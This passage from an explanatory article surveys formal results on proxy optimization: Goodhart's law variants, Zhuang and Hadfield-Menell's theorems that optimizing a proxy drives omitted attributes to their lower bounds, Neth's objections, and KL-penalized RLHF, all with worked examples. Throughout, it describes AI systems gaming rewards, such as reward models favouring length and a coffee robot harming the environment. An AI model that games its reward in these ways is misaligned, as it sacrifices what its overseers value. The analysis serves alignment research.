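# Formal results on optimizing proxies that omit part of the intended objective

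## What is a proxy that omits part of the objective, and how can optimizing it go wrong?

A proxy is a stand-in for a goal that people cannot measure or state in full. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Developers of AI systems also use proxies, because training needs a numerical score and nobody can write down everything that makes an outcome good. Researchers have recently proved theorems about what happens to the original goal when a capable system maximizes such a score.

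*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an online recommendation platform whose designers care about four things: ad revenue (which rises with watch time and clicks), the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build their score from revenue and engagement quality alone. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

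Suppose each of the four starts at 5. The designers care about the sum of all four, which is 20, but the score includes only revenue and engagement quality, so it is 10. The system then reranks the content until revenue and engagement quality reach 7 and diversity and well-being fall to 1. The budget still holds (49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100). The score rises to 14, while the sum the designers care about falls to 16.

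True utility, V, is what the people setting the goal care about. The proxy, U, is what the system optimizes instead. The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. In the example, X rises from −10 to −2 while V falls by 4, so U rises by 4. An optimizer that works only on U gains as much from a one-point increase in X as from a one-point increase in V.

An error in the proxy is not always harmful. For example, U = 2V + 3 misstates almost every value but still ranks every outcome correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve V's ranking of outcomes.

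### Kinds of proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that uses its publication count as a proxy for research success. At first the count and the research improve together. Then, because their time is limited, the staff stop caring how significant or original each paper is and publish many variations of the same one. Significance and originality are attributes, meaning measurable aspects of the world that contribute to V. The publication count is a subset proxy because it depends on only some of the valued attributes. The recommender's score is also a subset proxy.

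A tradeoff proxy includes every attribute but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose a department values significance three times as much as volume, so that V = volume + 3 × significance, but it maximizes the unweighted sum. A plan with volume 8 and significance 1 scores 9 on the proxy and has a true value of 11. A plan with 4 of each scores 8 and has a true value of 16. The department therefore picks the first plan, which is worse.

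Other proxies contain nothing that people value for its own sake and only correlate with what people do value. A department might reward citations because good work tends to attract them.

The right repair depends on the type of proxy. Repairing a subset proxy requires finding and measuring what is missing, and repairing a tradeoff proxy requires better weights. Relying on a correlated proxy requires a reason to think that the correlation will hold once people start acting on it. The rewards that developers use to train language models can have all three problems, since a model fitted to human ratings can miss some attributes, misjudge the weight of others and pick up accidental correlations.

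### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation through monetary targets, and each bank targeted the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. According to the first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He did not intend it as a serious law, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* he called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

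Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin had reformulated Goodhart's remark before her, and attempts to formalize it mathematically began only in recent years. Neither Goodhart's wording nor Strathern's is precise enough to prove or refute, and both leave open whether optimizing a measure that is no longer good is merely useless (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak version of the law) or harms the goal (their strong version).

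Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the saying runs together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy U is the true utility V plus a random error X, then choosing options with high U selects partly for high V and partly for lucky errors. If V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 4 has an expected true utility of only 2, though this is still better than the 1.5 expected from an option that scores 3. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

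Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the earlier relation between the proxy U and the objective V no longer holds. One cause is a proxy that was always too simple. Suppose that V = x − x²/100, and that someone who has only seen values of x up to 5 chooses U = x. At x = 5, U is 5 and V is 4.75, so the difference is small. At x = 100, V is zero, and at x = 200 it is −200. The other cause is a real change in how the world behaves. For instance, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct below it fails higher up. Extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart much as extrapolating beyond data differs from interpolating within them, and its failures are harder to predict.

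Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the record book without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

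Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with aims of their own. In the standard story, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Goodhart returned to this variant in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies a statistician who publishes a prediction formula, such as a credit score, to people who can then manipulate the inputs. Suppose each unit of an input adds 2 points to the score, and shifting the input by an amount a takes effort that an applicant values at 2a² points. The applicant does best with a shift of one half, which inflates the score by 1. A statistician who knows how much effort manipulation takes, as the paper assumes, can lower every score by 1 and predict accurately again, but applicants still waste the effort.

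Most theorems about proxy optimization concern regressional effects, extremal effects, and omission under scarce resources, as in the recommender example. They leave out rival agents and causal tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant don't treat omission as a separate category. They classify a metric that tracks only some of the goal's causes as regressional or extremal, depending on how the neglected causes are distributed. Scarcity adds another mechanism, because raising the measured attributes uses up resources the others need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimizer that settles on a final state leaves the omitted attributes at their worst possible values.

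### Optimization power

How much an omission matters depends on how strongly the system optimizes the proxy. Optimization power is the degree to which outcomes concentrate on those the proxy scores highest. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a number k ≥ 0. At k = 0, outcomes keep their original probabilities. As k rises, the expected proxy score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on outcomes whose score is close to the maximum. One rule with these properties, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each outcome's original probability by e^(kU), where U is its proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. With two equally likely outcomes that score 0 and 1, the better-scoring one has a probability of 73% at k = 1 and 99.3% at k = 5.

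The theorems use three more concrete pictures of optimization.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system starts from an initial state and changes the attributes step by step, within the resource budget, until the proxy U reaches or approaches its highest available value. The recommender's move from four 5s to two 7s and two 1s could be part of such a path. The model doesn't specify the path or the speed, so, as Neth points out, its results describe the long run and don't show how soon problems begin.

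El-Mhamdi and Hoang study selection, in which someone ranks a large pool of options by U and keeps only the top fraction. Keeping the top 1% applies more optimization power than keeping the top 10%. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a similar method that keeps only options with U above some threshold. They suggest that it could describe an agent that picks at random among the actions that are good enough.

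Kwa and colleagues' main concern, however, is training with a penalty, which is how developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. The developers begin with a pretrained model, whose behaviour serves as the base policy, the reference for what is normal. They fit a reward model to human judgments, and that reward is the proxy. Then they train the language model to maximize

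expected U − β × (KL divergence from the base policy).

The penalty is meant to keep the policy's output similar to the text on which the reward model learned to be accurate. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and lowering β increases the optimization power.

### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Its units are called nats.

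Suppose a base policy gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%. The ordinary answer contributes 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.086 and the odd one 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.230, so the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.144 nats. If the odd answer had started at 0.01% and training had raised it to the same 10%, the divergence would be 0.60 nats. The odd answer would have become a thousand times more likely instead of ten times, but the divergence penalty would be only about four times as large, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If the base policy never gives an answer, putting any probability on that answer makes the divergence infinite.

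Selection can be measured in the same unit. Keeping only the top 1% of a base policy's outputs moves the distribution by ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The Boltzmann optimizer with power k gives exactly the policy that maximizes the penalized objective when β = 1/k.

### Heavy and light tails

Several of the results depend on how often the error takes extreme values. Human height is light-tailed, with the tallest person on record standing 2.72 metres, less than twice the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and the richest people own more than a million times the average.

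A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number t, the chance of exceeding x multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit as x grows. This means the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. For example, a quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x² is heavy-tailed, and one that exceeds x with probability e^(−x) is light-tailed. The chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 100 for the first and about 1 in 22,000 for the second. The chance of exceeding 20 is 1 in 400 for the first and about 1 in 485 million for the second.

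Large sums tend to arise differently in the two cases. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, most likely both are very tall, but if they have a combined fortune of 20 billion dollars, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. A proxy score is also a sum, of V and X, so a very high score can come from V, X or both.

A language model with a finite context window can receive only finitely many inputs, so its reward has a maximum and therefore cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward or an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

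### Nearly right goals

The theorems concern whether the result is nearly good when a capable system learns a goal that is nearly right. It may not be if "value is fragile", meaning that a system optimizing a slightly altered copy of human values could produce a world that is worthless by the original values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published examples of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that developers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. Their concern is with systems far more capable than those in the examples.

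Much depends on what "nearly" means. A proxy may cover all but one of the attributes that people value, disagree with V about only a small share of possible outcomes, or correlate closely with V across ordinary cases. For example, when X is independent of V and its standard deviation is a tenth of V's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives a correlation of 0.995 between U and V. "Nearly good" could mean close to the best attainable V, better than the starting point, or merely no worse than the base policy.

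## When does optimizing some valued attributes drive the others to their worst values?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model extends the recommender example to any number of attributes and to a wide range of utility functions and resource constraints.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each valued attribute. True utility V and the cost function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. More of one attribute, with the others fixed, is always better but uses more resources. A state is feasible if C is at most zero and each attribute i is at or above its lower bound b_i. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the lower bounds as limits from outside the system, such as changes in users' behaviour or regulation. For example, people might leave a platform before its content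 could get any worse.

The proxy U is a subset proxy, continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. No other property of U matters, including whether it weighs those attributes as V does.

As the system moves continuously through feasible states, U must approach its supremum, the smallest number that no feasible state's score exceeds, or grow without limit if scores have no upper bound. The model doesn't specify the path, so its results hold for every optimization algorithm that satisfies these conditions.

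### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in the final state (Theorem 1).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled on a final state with the highest feasible value of the proxy U, but some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound. Lowering k slightly, while keeping it above the bound, leaves U unchanged because U doesn't depend on k. It also frees some resources, because the cost function C is strictly increasing in k. Since C is continuous, those resources are enough to raise some included attribute j by at least a little. U is strictly increasing in j, so the new state is feasible and has a higher U than the final state, which contradicts the assumption. Every omitted attribute must therefore be at its lower bound in the final state.

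The recommender's reranked feed, with two attributes at 7 and two at 1, had not yet reached such a final state. Cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. The score goes up, even though the designers lose a full point of diversity for 0.07 points of revenue.

The omitted attributes approach their lower bounds even if the system never settles on one state, provided that the feasible states form a closed and bounded region and U tends to its maximum. The included attributes may keep shifting among equally good combinations forever. If an omitted attribute did not approach its lower bound, the path would keep returning close to a state where U is at its maximum and that attribute is above its bound. The exchange argument rules out such a state.

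The proof doesn't depend on V, so it would work equally well for an omitted attribute that nobody values. Neth uses this to extend the theorem to correlated proxies. If people value only x but reward y, and the two draw on the same resources, maximizing y pushes x to its lower bound. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization.

Theorem 1 alone does not prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". For instance, if an omitted attribute uses a lot of resources and contributes little to V, it may be at its lower bound even in the best feasible state.

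### A two-attribute example

Neth gives a small example of the harmful case. A state has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and the intended objective is V = x + y. The cost function allows any state where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as many resources as the unit before it. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is U = x.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, which gives V = 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where V = 6 and the cost is 16 out of 20. A system that maximizes x can first use the four spare units to raise x to 3.58 while y stays at 3. V rises to 6.58, close to the best possible. Any further increase in x requires lowering y.

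| Lowest y allowed | Final x (the proxy U) | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5850 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.0000 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.1699 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.2479 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.3219 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.3219 | −95.68 |

The first one-unit reduction in y raises x by 0.415, the second by 0.170, and the third by 0.078. Once y reaches 0, further reductions can add less than 0.08 to x in total, because x can never exceed log₂ 20, about 4.3219. The system still makes them, since each one raises the score slightly. If y has a lower bound of 0, the system stops at V = 4.25, which is worse than the 6 it started from. If the lower bound is −10, it stops at about V = −5.7.

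If y has no lower bound, the system never stops. No state attains the score of log₂ 20, so there is always a slightly better one with a lower y, and V falls forever. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because there is no final state. Hadfield-Menell said in a 2021 episode of Imbue's podcast, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, that optimizing any fixed proxy eventually drives utility to a minimum at certain features, or drives it down without limit "if you don't hit any environmental bounds".

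In this example, the error X = U − V equals −y. As y falls from 0 to −10, X rises by 10 and V falls by 9.93, so U rises by 0.07.

An omitted attribute can reach its worst value without the outcome being the worst possible. Cross and colleagues summarize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper as giving conditions under which omitting one attribute always results in catastrophe. They define a proxy as catastrophic if optimizing it pushes V down to the lowest value of any state. With both lower bounds at 0, the worst feasible state is (0, 0), where V = 0, but the system ends at V = 4.25 because x is still high. Whenever the lower bounds are finite, the theorems are weaker than this summary.

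### Loss below any chosen level

Theorem 2 states when a loss like the one in the example is unavoidable. Choose any number v as a level of true utility, and consider the set of all states that have C at most zero and V at least v. This set ignores the lower bounds. The theorem is that two conditions are equivalent:

- The set is compact for every level v.
- For every level v, every proxy of the kind described above and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that if k's lower bound is below B, optimizing the proxy forces V down to v or less.

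Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" when it forces true utility down to a level u in this way. If the proxy U tends to its supremum, true utility V eventually stays at or below u. If U only returns near its supremum from time to time, V repeatedly falls to u or below but may recover in between.

Because B is quantified last, it can depend on the level v, the proxy, the choice of omitted attribute and the lower bounds of all the other attributes, which stay fixed. In the two-attribute example, V ends below 0 if y's lower bound is below about −4.3, and below −100 if the bound is below about −104.3. When every attribute has a finite lower bound, V can't fall below its value at the state where all of them are at their bounds, so the loss is limited. The phrase "arbitrarily low utility" in the paper's abstract therefore describes what happens across worlds with lower and lower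 bounds.

Neth restates the theorem using the lower bound of *some* omitted attribute, while the original uses *any*. The original is stronger because one low enough bound is sufficient, no matter which omitted attribute has it.

### What compactness means

For states described by finitely many numbers, a set is compact when it is closed (it includes its own edges) and bounded. The sets in this condition are always closed because C and V are continuous, so the condition only requires them to be bounded. This means no attribute can go towards plus or minus infinity while the state stays feasible and V stays at or above v. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as requiring that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

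The two-attribute example meets the condition. The cost function keeps x and y below 4.33 each, so if their sum is at least v, neither can be below v − 4.33. For any v, the states that satisfy these bounds therefore lie inside a finite square.

Neth also gives an example that fails it. Let V = x + 2y, let the cost function allow any state with x + y at most 5, and let the proxy be U = y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so V rises as the state moves towards lower x and higher y. If both attributes have a lower bound of 0, the system ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where V = 10, the best possible value. If x can go down to −10, the system ends with y = 15 and V = 20. In both cases the omitted attribute ends at its worst value, as Theorem 1 requires, but V has not fallen.

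This doesn't make every proxy safe in that world. If the designers had chosen U = x instead, with y free to fall to −10, the system would end at x = 15 and y = −10, where V is −5. If y could fall further, V would be lower still. At least one proxy avoids the loss when compactness fails, but none does when compactness holds and the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

### Why the proxy passes the cap

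The proof that compactness forces the loss reuses the exchange argument. The two-attribute example illustrates each step, with the level v set to the example's starting utility, 6.

1. Take all the affordable states where V is at least v and where every attribute other than k respects its lower bound. If there are none, V is below v in every feasible state and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the set is compact, and a continuous function on a compact set always attains a maximum. So there is a highest proxy score compatible with V being at least v, and this is the cap. In the example the cap is x = 4, which the state (4, 2) attains. Its cost is 16 + 4 = 20 and its V is exactly 6.

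2. Start from the state that attains the cap, lower the omitted attribute k slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. The new state is affordable and its score is above the cap. It is also feasible as long as k's lower bound is below the value k had at the cap. That value can serve as B. In the example B is 2, so any lower bound on y below 2 is low enough.

3. The highest available score is now above the cap. Since U approaches the highest available score, the system sooner or later passes the cap. Every feasible state beyond the cap has V below v, because the cap was the highest score that any state with V of at least v could have. In the example, any feasible state with x above 4 has V below 6. At x = 4.1, for instance, y can be at most 1.51, so V is at most 5.61.

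The last step makes the result independent of the algorithm because it doesn't depend on a particular path. A careful optimizer crosses the cap just as a careless one does. The table also shows this crossing. With a lower bound of exactly 2 on y, the system ends with V = 6, and with any lower bound below 2, it ends with a lower V than it had at the start.

For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that compactness fails at some level v. Some attribute can then go to infinity along a sequence of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have V of at least v. They construct a proxy whose score rises to its supremum along such a sequence, and a path that keeps returning to those states, so V never stays below v permanently. The construction checks the cost constraint but not the lower bounds. The proof that compactness leads to loss, the direction that supports the warning, is therefore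 more secure. That result still depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, and Neth objects that compactness also excludes every V that has a lower limit.

### Diminishing returns and shared resources

Compactness is an abstract condition, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives a more economic one that implies it. It uses a quantity they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

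sensitivity of attribute i = (∂V/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i),

where s_i is the attribute's current value. The numerator is how fast V rises with the attribute, and the denominator is how fast the cost rises. Sensitivity is thus the extra utility from spending one more small unit of resources on that attribute. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), glosses it as how much the person cares about the attribute at the moment.

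In the two-attribute example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2^x × ln 2), and the same formula holds for y. At (3, 3) both sensitivities are 0.18, so a unit of resources does equally well in either attribute. When the system reaches x = 4.25 and y = 0, the sensitivity of x has dropped to 0.08 and that of y has risen to 1.44. The system is then moving resources from y to x, although a unit does about 19 times as much good in y.

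Proposition 1 has three conditions, which together are sufficient for compactness:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
- V and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate functions of the individual attributes. One attribute's level then has no effect on what another is worth or what it costs.
- The cost of every attribute rises at no less than some fixed positive rate, at every level of the attribute.

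These conditions suffice because they make the person's utility fall without limit as the world moves further from its starting state in a fixed direction. Some attributes must fall to free resources for the ones that rise, since otherwise resource use would grow until the state was infeasible. Far enough out, a unit of resources used on the rising attributes adds very little utility, say less than 0.1 units. Taking that unit from the falling attributes loses at least some fixed amount, say 0.5 units, because their sensitivity can't decrease as they fall. Each unit of resources moved then reduces the person's utility by at least 0.4 units. The third condition ensures that going further always means moving more resources, so the total loss has no limit.

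The conditions are stricter than necessary. Neth's two-attribute example fails the third because the cost of y hardly changes when y is already very low. Moving y from −10 to −11 frees only 0.0005 units of the budget of 20. Compactness still holds there, as the finite square showed. The example with V = x + 2y fails the first condition. Its sensitivities are 1 and 2 at every state, so sacrificing x for y never stops being worthwhile.

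Hadfield-Menell interprets these conditions as a combination of diminishing returns and shared resources, both of which are common. The thesis gives the example of a coffee-making robot instructed with a metric for ranking drinks. The metric omits legality and the environment. To leave more money for brewing equipment, the robot starts buying beans from black-market producers who damage the environment. The coffee improves, but the owner cares more about the damage than about the improvement. Because beans and equipment share one budget, improving the flavour leads to environmental harm.

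Economists had studied the problem for human workers. According to Hadfield-Menell, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best reward for a task that is easy to measure depends on how it affects effort on tasks that are hard to measure. Their example is paying teachers a fixed salary instead of tying pay to test scores, so that teachers don't neglect creative problem-solving to prepare students for tests. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy give a similar example of an auto-repair shop that rewards mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need.

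These economists ask how strong the incentive on the measured task should be, and sometimes conclude that it should be weaker. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, the incentive can't be weakened, because the system always increases the proxy until it reaches its maximum.

### The recommender, taken to its end

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the recommendation platform begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being start high. Their plot shows V rising at first as the system optimizes revenue and engagement quality, then levelling off and falling quickly.

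Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Their squares sum to 100, the whole budget, and V = 16. As the system shifts resources to the two measured attributes, V rises to 20 when all four are at 5, the highest possible total if no attribute can be negative. The score is only 10 there, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are both at √50, or about 7.07, and the other two are at 0. The score and V are then both about 14.1, so V is below its starting value of 16.

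Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a loss whichever pair of attributes the designers measure. With these formulas, the final V depends only on how many attributes the proxy counts equally. It is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four, so leaving out a single attribute lowers V by 2.7.

This example can't show an unlimited loss, although the paper attributes the loss to Theorem 2. The cost function squares the attributes, so below zero, making well-being more negative would use up the budget instead of freeing it. This violates the model's assumption that the cost function strictly increases in each attribute. If the lower bound on diversity and well-being were −10 instead of 0, the system would still leave both at 0, and V would still end at 14.1.

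The loss is again unlimited if the cost function keeps falling as an attribute goes below zero. Suppose each attribute s costs 2^s and the budget is 128, which is exactly enough for all four attributes to equal 5. With lower bounds of 0, optimizing revenue and engagement quality raises each to 5.98 and leaves V at about 12. If diversity and well-being can fall to −10, revenue and engagement quality each rise by another 0.02, and V ends at about −8. If they can fall to −100, V ends at about −188.

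## Which assumptions does the omitted-attribute theorem rest on?

Neth accepts Theorem 1, under which a system that settles on a final state leaves every omitted attribute at its lower bound, but disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about when this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness as the condition, which Neth argues is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

### Lower bounds that are not low

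Compactness guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose the earlier two-attribute example, with V = x + y, the proxy U = x, a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and lower bounds of 0, starts instead at (2, 2), where V is 4. The system ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, where V is about 4.25. People end up slightly better off, even though compactness holds and the proxy ignores y. They would lose only if y could fall below about −0.26.

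Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives no way to tell how low the lower bounds on real attributes are. For some attributes the worst case is mild, since a feed can't become less diverse than one that shows everyone the same video. The worst case for people's health is much more severe, and the theorem is a serious warning only about attributes whose worst case is severe.

### Utility functions with a lower limit

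Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function V that is bounded below, meaning that V never falls below some number m. If m is the level of V in the compactness condition, the set that must be compact contains every state that satisfies the cost constraint, because every state has V of at least m. This set is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because a state that satisfies the constraint still satisfies it after an attribute is lowered by any amount.

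Yet a lower bound on utility doesn't prevent the harm. Neth replaces V = x + y with the sigmoid function V = 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as x + y does. V is 0.998 at (3, 3). If the system maximizes x while y can fall to −10, V ends at 0.003, so almost all value is lost even though compactness fails. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, since unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

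A small change to the condition answers this objection. The proof that compactness leads to loss deals with one level of V at a time, and in the sigmoid example the set of feasible states at or above a level fails to be compact only when that level is 0 or lower. At the level 0.9, the set is compact, and V ends below 0.9 if y can fall below about −2.1. One could therefore require that, for every state s, the feasible states at least as good as s form a compact set. The sigmoid satisfies this version. The same proof then shows that V ends no higher than at s if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The first objection still stands, because the result depends on how low the bounds are.

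### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, which apply to the lower bounds as they are. Minimal Balance holds when at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximizes V.

Theorem 1 implies that the final state has every omitted attribute at its lower bound. Under Minimal Balance, no such state has the highest feasible V, so the final state is worse than the best one. In the two-attribute example, the best state has y = 3.32, well above the lower bound of 0, and the system ends with V = 4.25 instead of 6.64.

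Minimal Balance can fail. In one of Neth's examples, V = x + 2y, the budget is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, both lower bounds are 0, and the proxy is U = y. Any given level of x now uses eight times as much of the budget as before, and a unit of x adds half as much to V as a unit of y. The best feasible state is x = 0 and y = 3.58, and maximizing y leads to the same state. Compactness holds in this example, so it doesn't imply Minimal Balance. The sigmoid example shows that Minimal Balance doesn't imply compactness either.

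Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed stock of resources, a good agreement would give something to at least one of the people the proxy omits. The analogy is weaker when the proxy omits only attributes that use many resources and matter little, as in the example with resource-intensive x.

People may care less about whether optimizing the proxy reaches the best possible state than about whether it improves on the starting state. Actual Balance is the assumption that some omitted attribute k starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with k at its lower bound has a lower V than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the system ends in a state with k at its lower bound, so it ends with a lower V than it started with.

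Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because V starts at 6 and no feasible state with y = 0 has V above 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), because V starts at 4. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have k at its lower bound.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Theorem 1 establishes where the system ends up, and the condition adds that every such outcome is worse than the present. The condition is useful for identifying what to check, which is whether the proxy omits something whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. Neth thinks proxies often do. In the publishing department example, more papers might justify a little less significance in each, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. The condition is much less plausible if the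 omitted attributes are already near their minimums.

The conditions also differ in how precisely people must be able to measure V. Compactness, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it, still holds after multiplying V by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it may not hold after applying a sigmoid to V. Actual Balance holds under any change to V that keeps the ranking of states, and Neth notes that the ranking may leave some pairs of states uncompared. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Someone who can't put a number on community well-being can still judge that no amount of revenue would make up for its collapse.

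### How large the loss is

Both balance conditions show that there is a loss but not how big it is. Neth defines two measures, assuming that a single state maximizes the proxy:

- Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible V minus V in the state that maximizes the proxy.
- Actual proxy loss is V in the starting state minus V in the state that maximizes the proxy.

In the two-attribute example with lower bounds of 0, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2). The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss because the best state is at least as good as the starting state.

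The ideal loss is the most that people should give up to replace the proxy with V itself. If discovering and maximizing V uses up 2 units, people end up with 4.64, which beats the proxy's 4.25. If it uses up 3, they end up with 3.64 and the proxy is better. Someone starting at (3, 3) should do neither, because leaving the world alone keeps V at 6. These comparisons assume more than either balance condition does, because differences in V must be meaningful and V must be measured in the same units as what people give up.

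### One budget for everything

Theorem 1 requires the cost function to rise strictly with every attribute, so that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources for an included one. Suppose instead that x and y have separate budgets, 2^x ≤ 10 and 2^y ≤ 10. A system that maximizes x stops at x = 3.32 and gains nothing by lowering y. It may end in the best state, where V is 6.64, but it also gains nothing by keeping y high, so y may still fall.

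Even a weak link between the budgets makes the theorem apply again. Suppose the constraint is 2^x + 0.001 × 2^y ≤ 10. Lowering y from 3 to 0 now raises x by 0.001, and a system that optimizes fully will make this change even though V falls by 3. The theorem requires that lowering y free some of the budget for x, but the amount can be arbitrarily small.

Employers sometimes separate budgets on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. They conclude that an employer who can divide the tasks between two workers should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to the other, and should tie the first worker's pay more strongly to results, because that worker has no unmeasured task to neglect.

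### Attributes that have to rise together

The theorem also fails when the system can't raise an included attribute without raising an omitted one. Suppose a farm maximizes its yearly harvest, x, and its score omits soil quality, y, which people also value. As before, V = x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and the lower bounds are 0, but now the harvest can't exceed what the soil supports, so x ≤ y. When x and y are equal, lowering y frees resources, but the farm can't use them to increase the harvest. It maximizes x by raising both until the budget runs out at x = y ≈ 3.32, which also maximizes V.

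This protection depends on how tightly soil quality limits the harvest. Suppose fertilizer lets the harvest x exceed the soil's quality y by up to d, so that x ≤ y + d.

| Margin d | Final harvest x | Final soil quality y | Final V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.23 | 4.47 |
| No link | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The farm keeps the soil only as good as the harvest requires. A system that finds a way to farm without good soil has in effect increased d. A link that protects an omitted attribute from a weak optimizer may therefore not protect it from a stronger one.

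Economists call attributes that compete substitutes and attributes that support each other complements. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how the difference affects pay. In their teacher example, tests measure basic skills with some noise, and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The school pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. When the teacher puts some effort into both, the best α is

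α = (m₁ − m₂ × c₁₂/c₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)).

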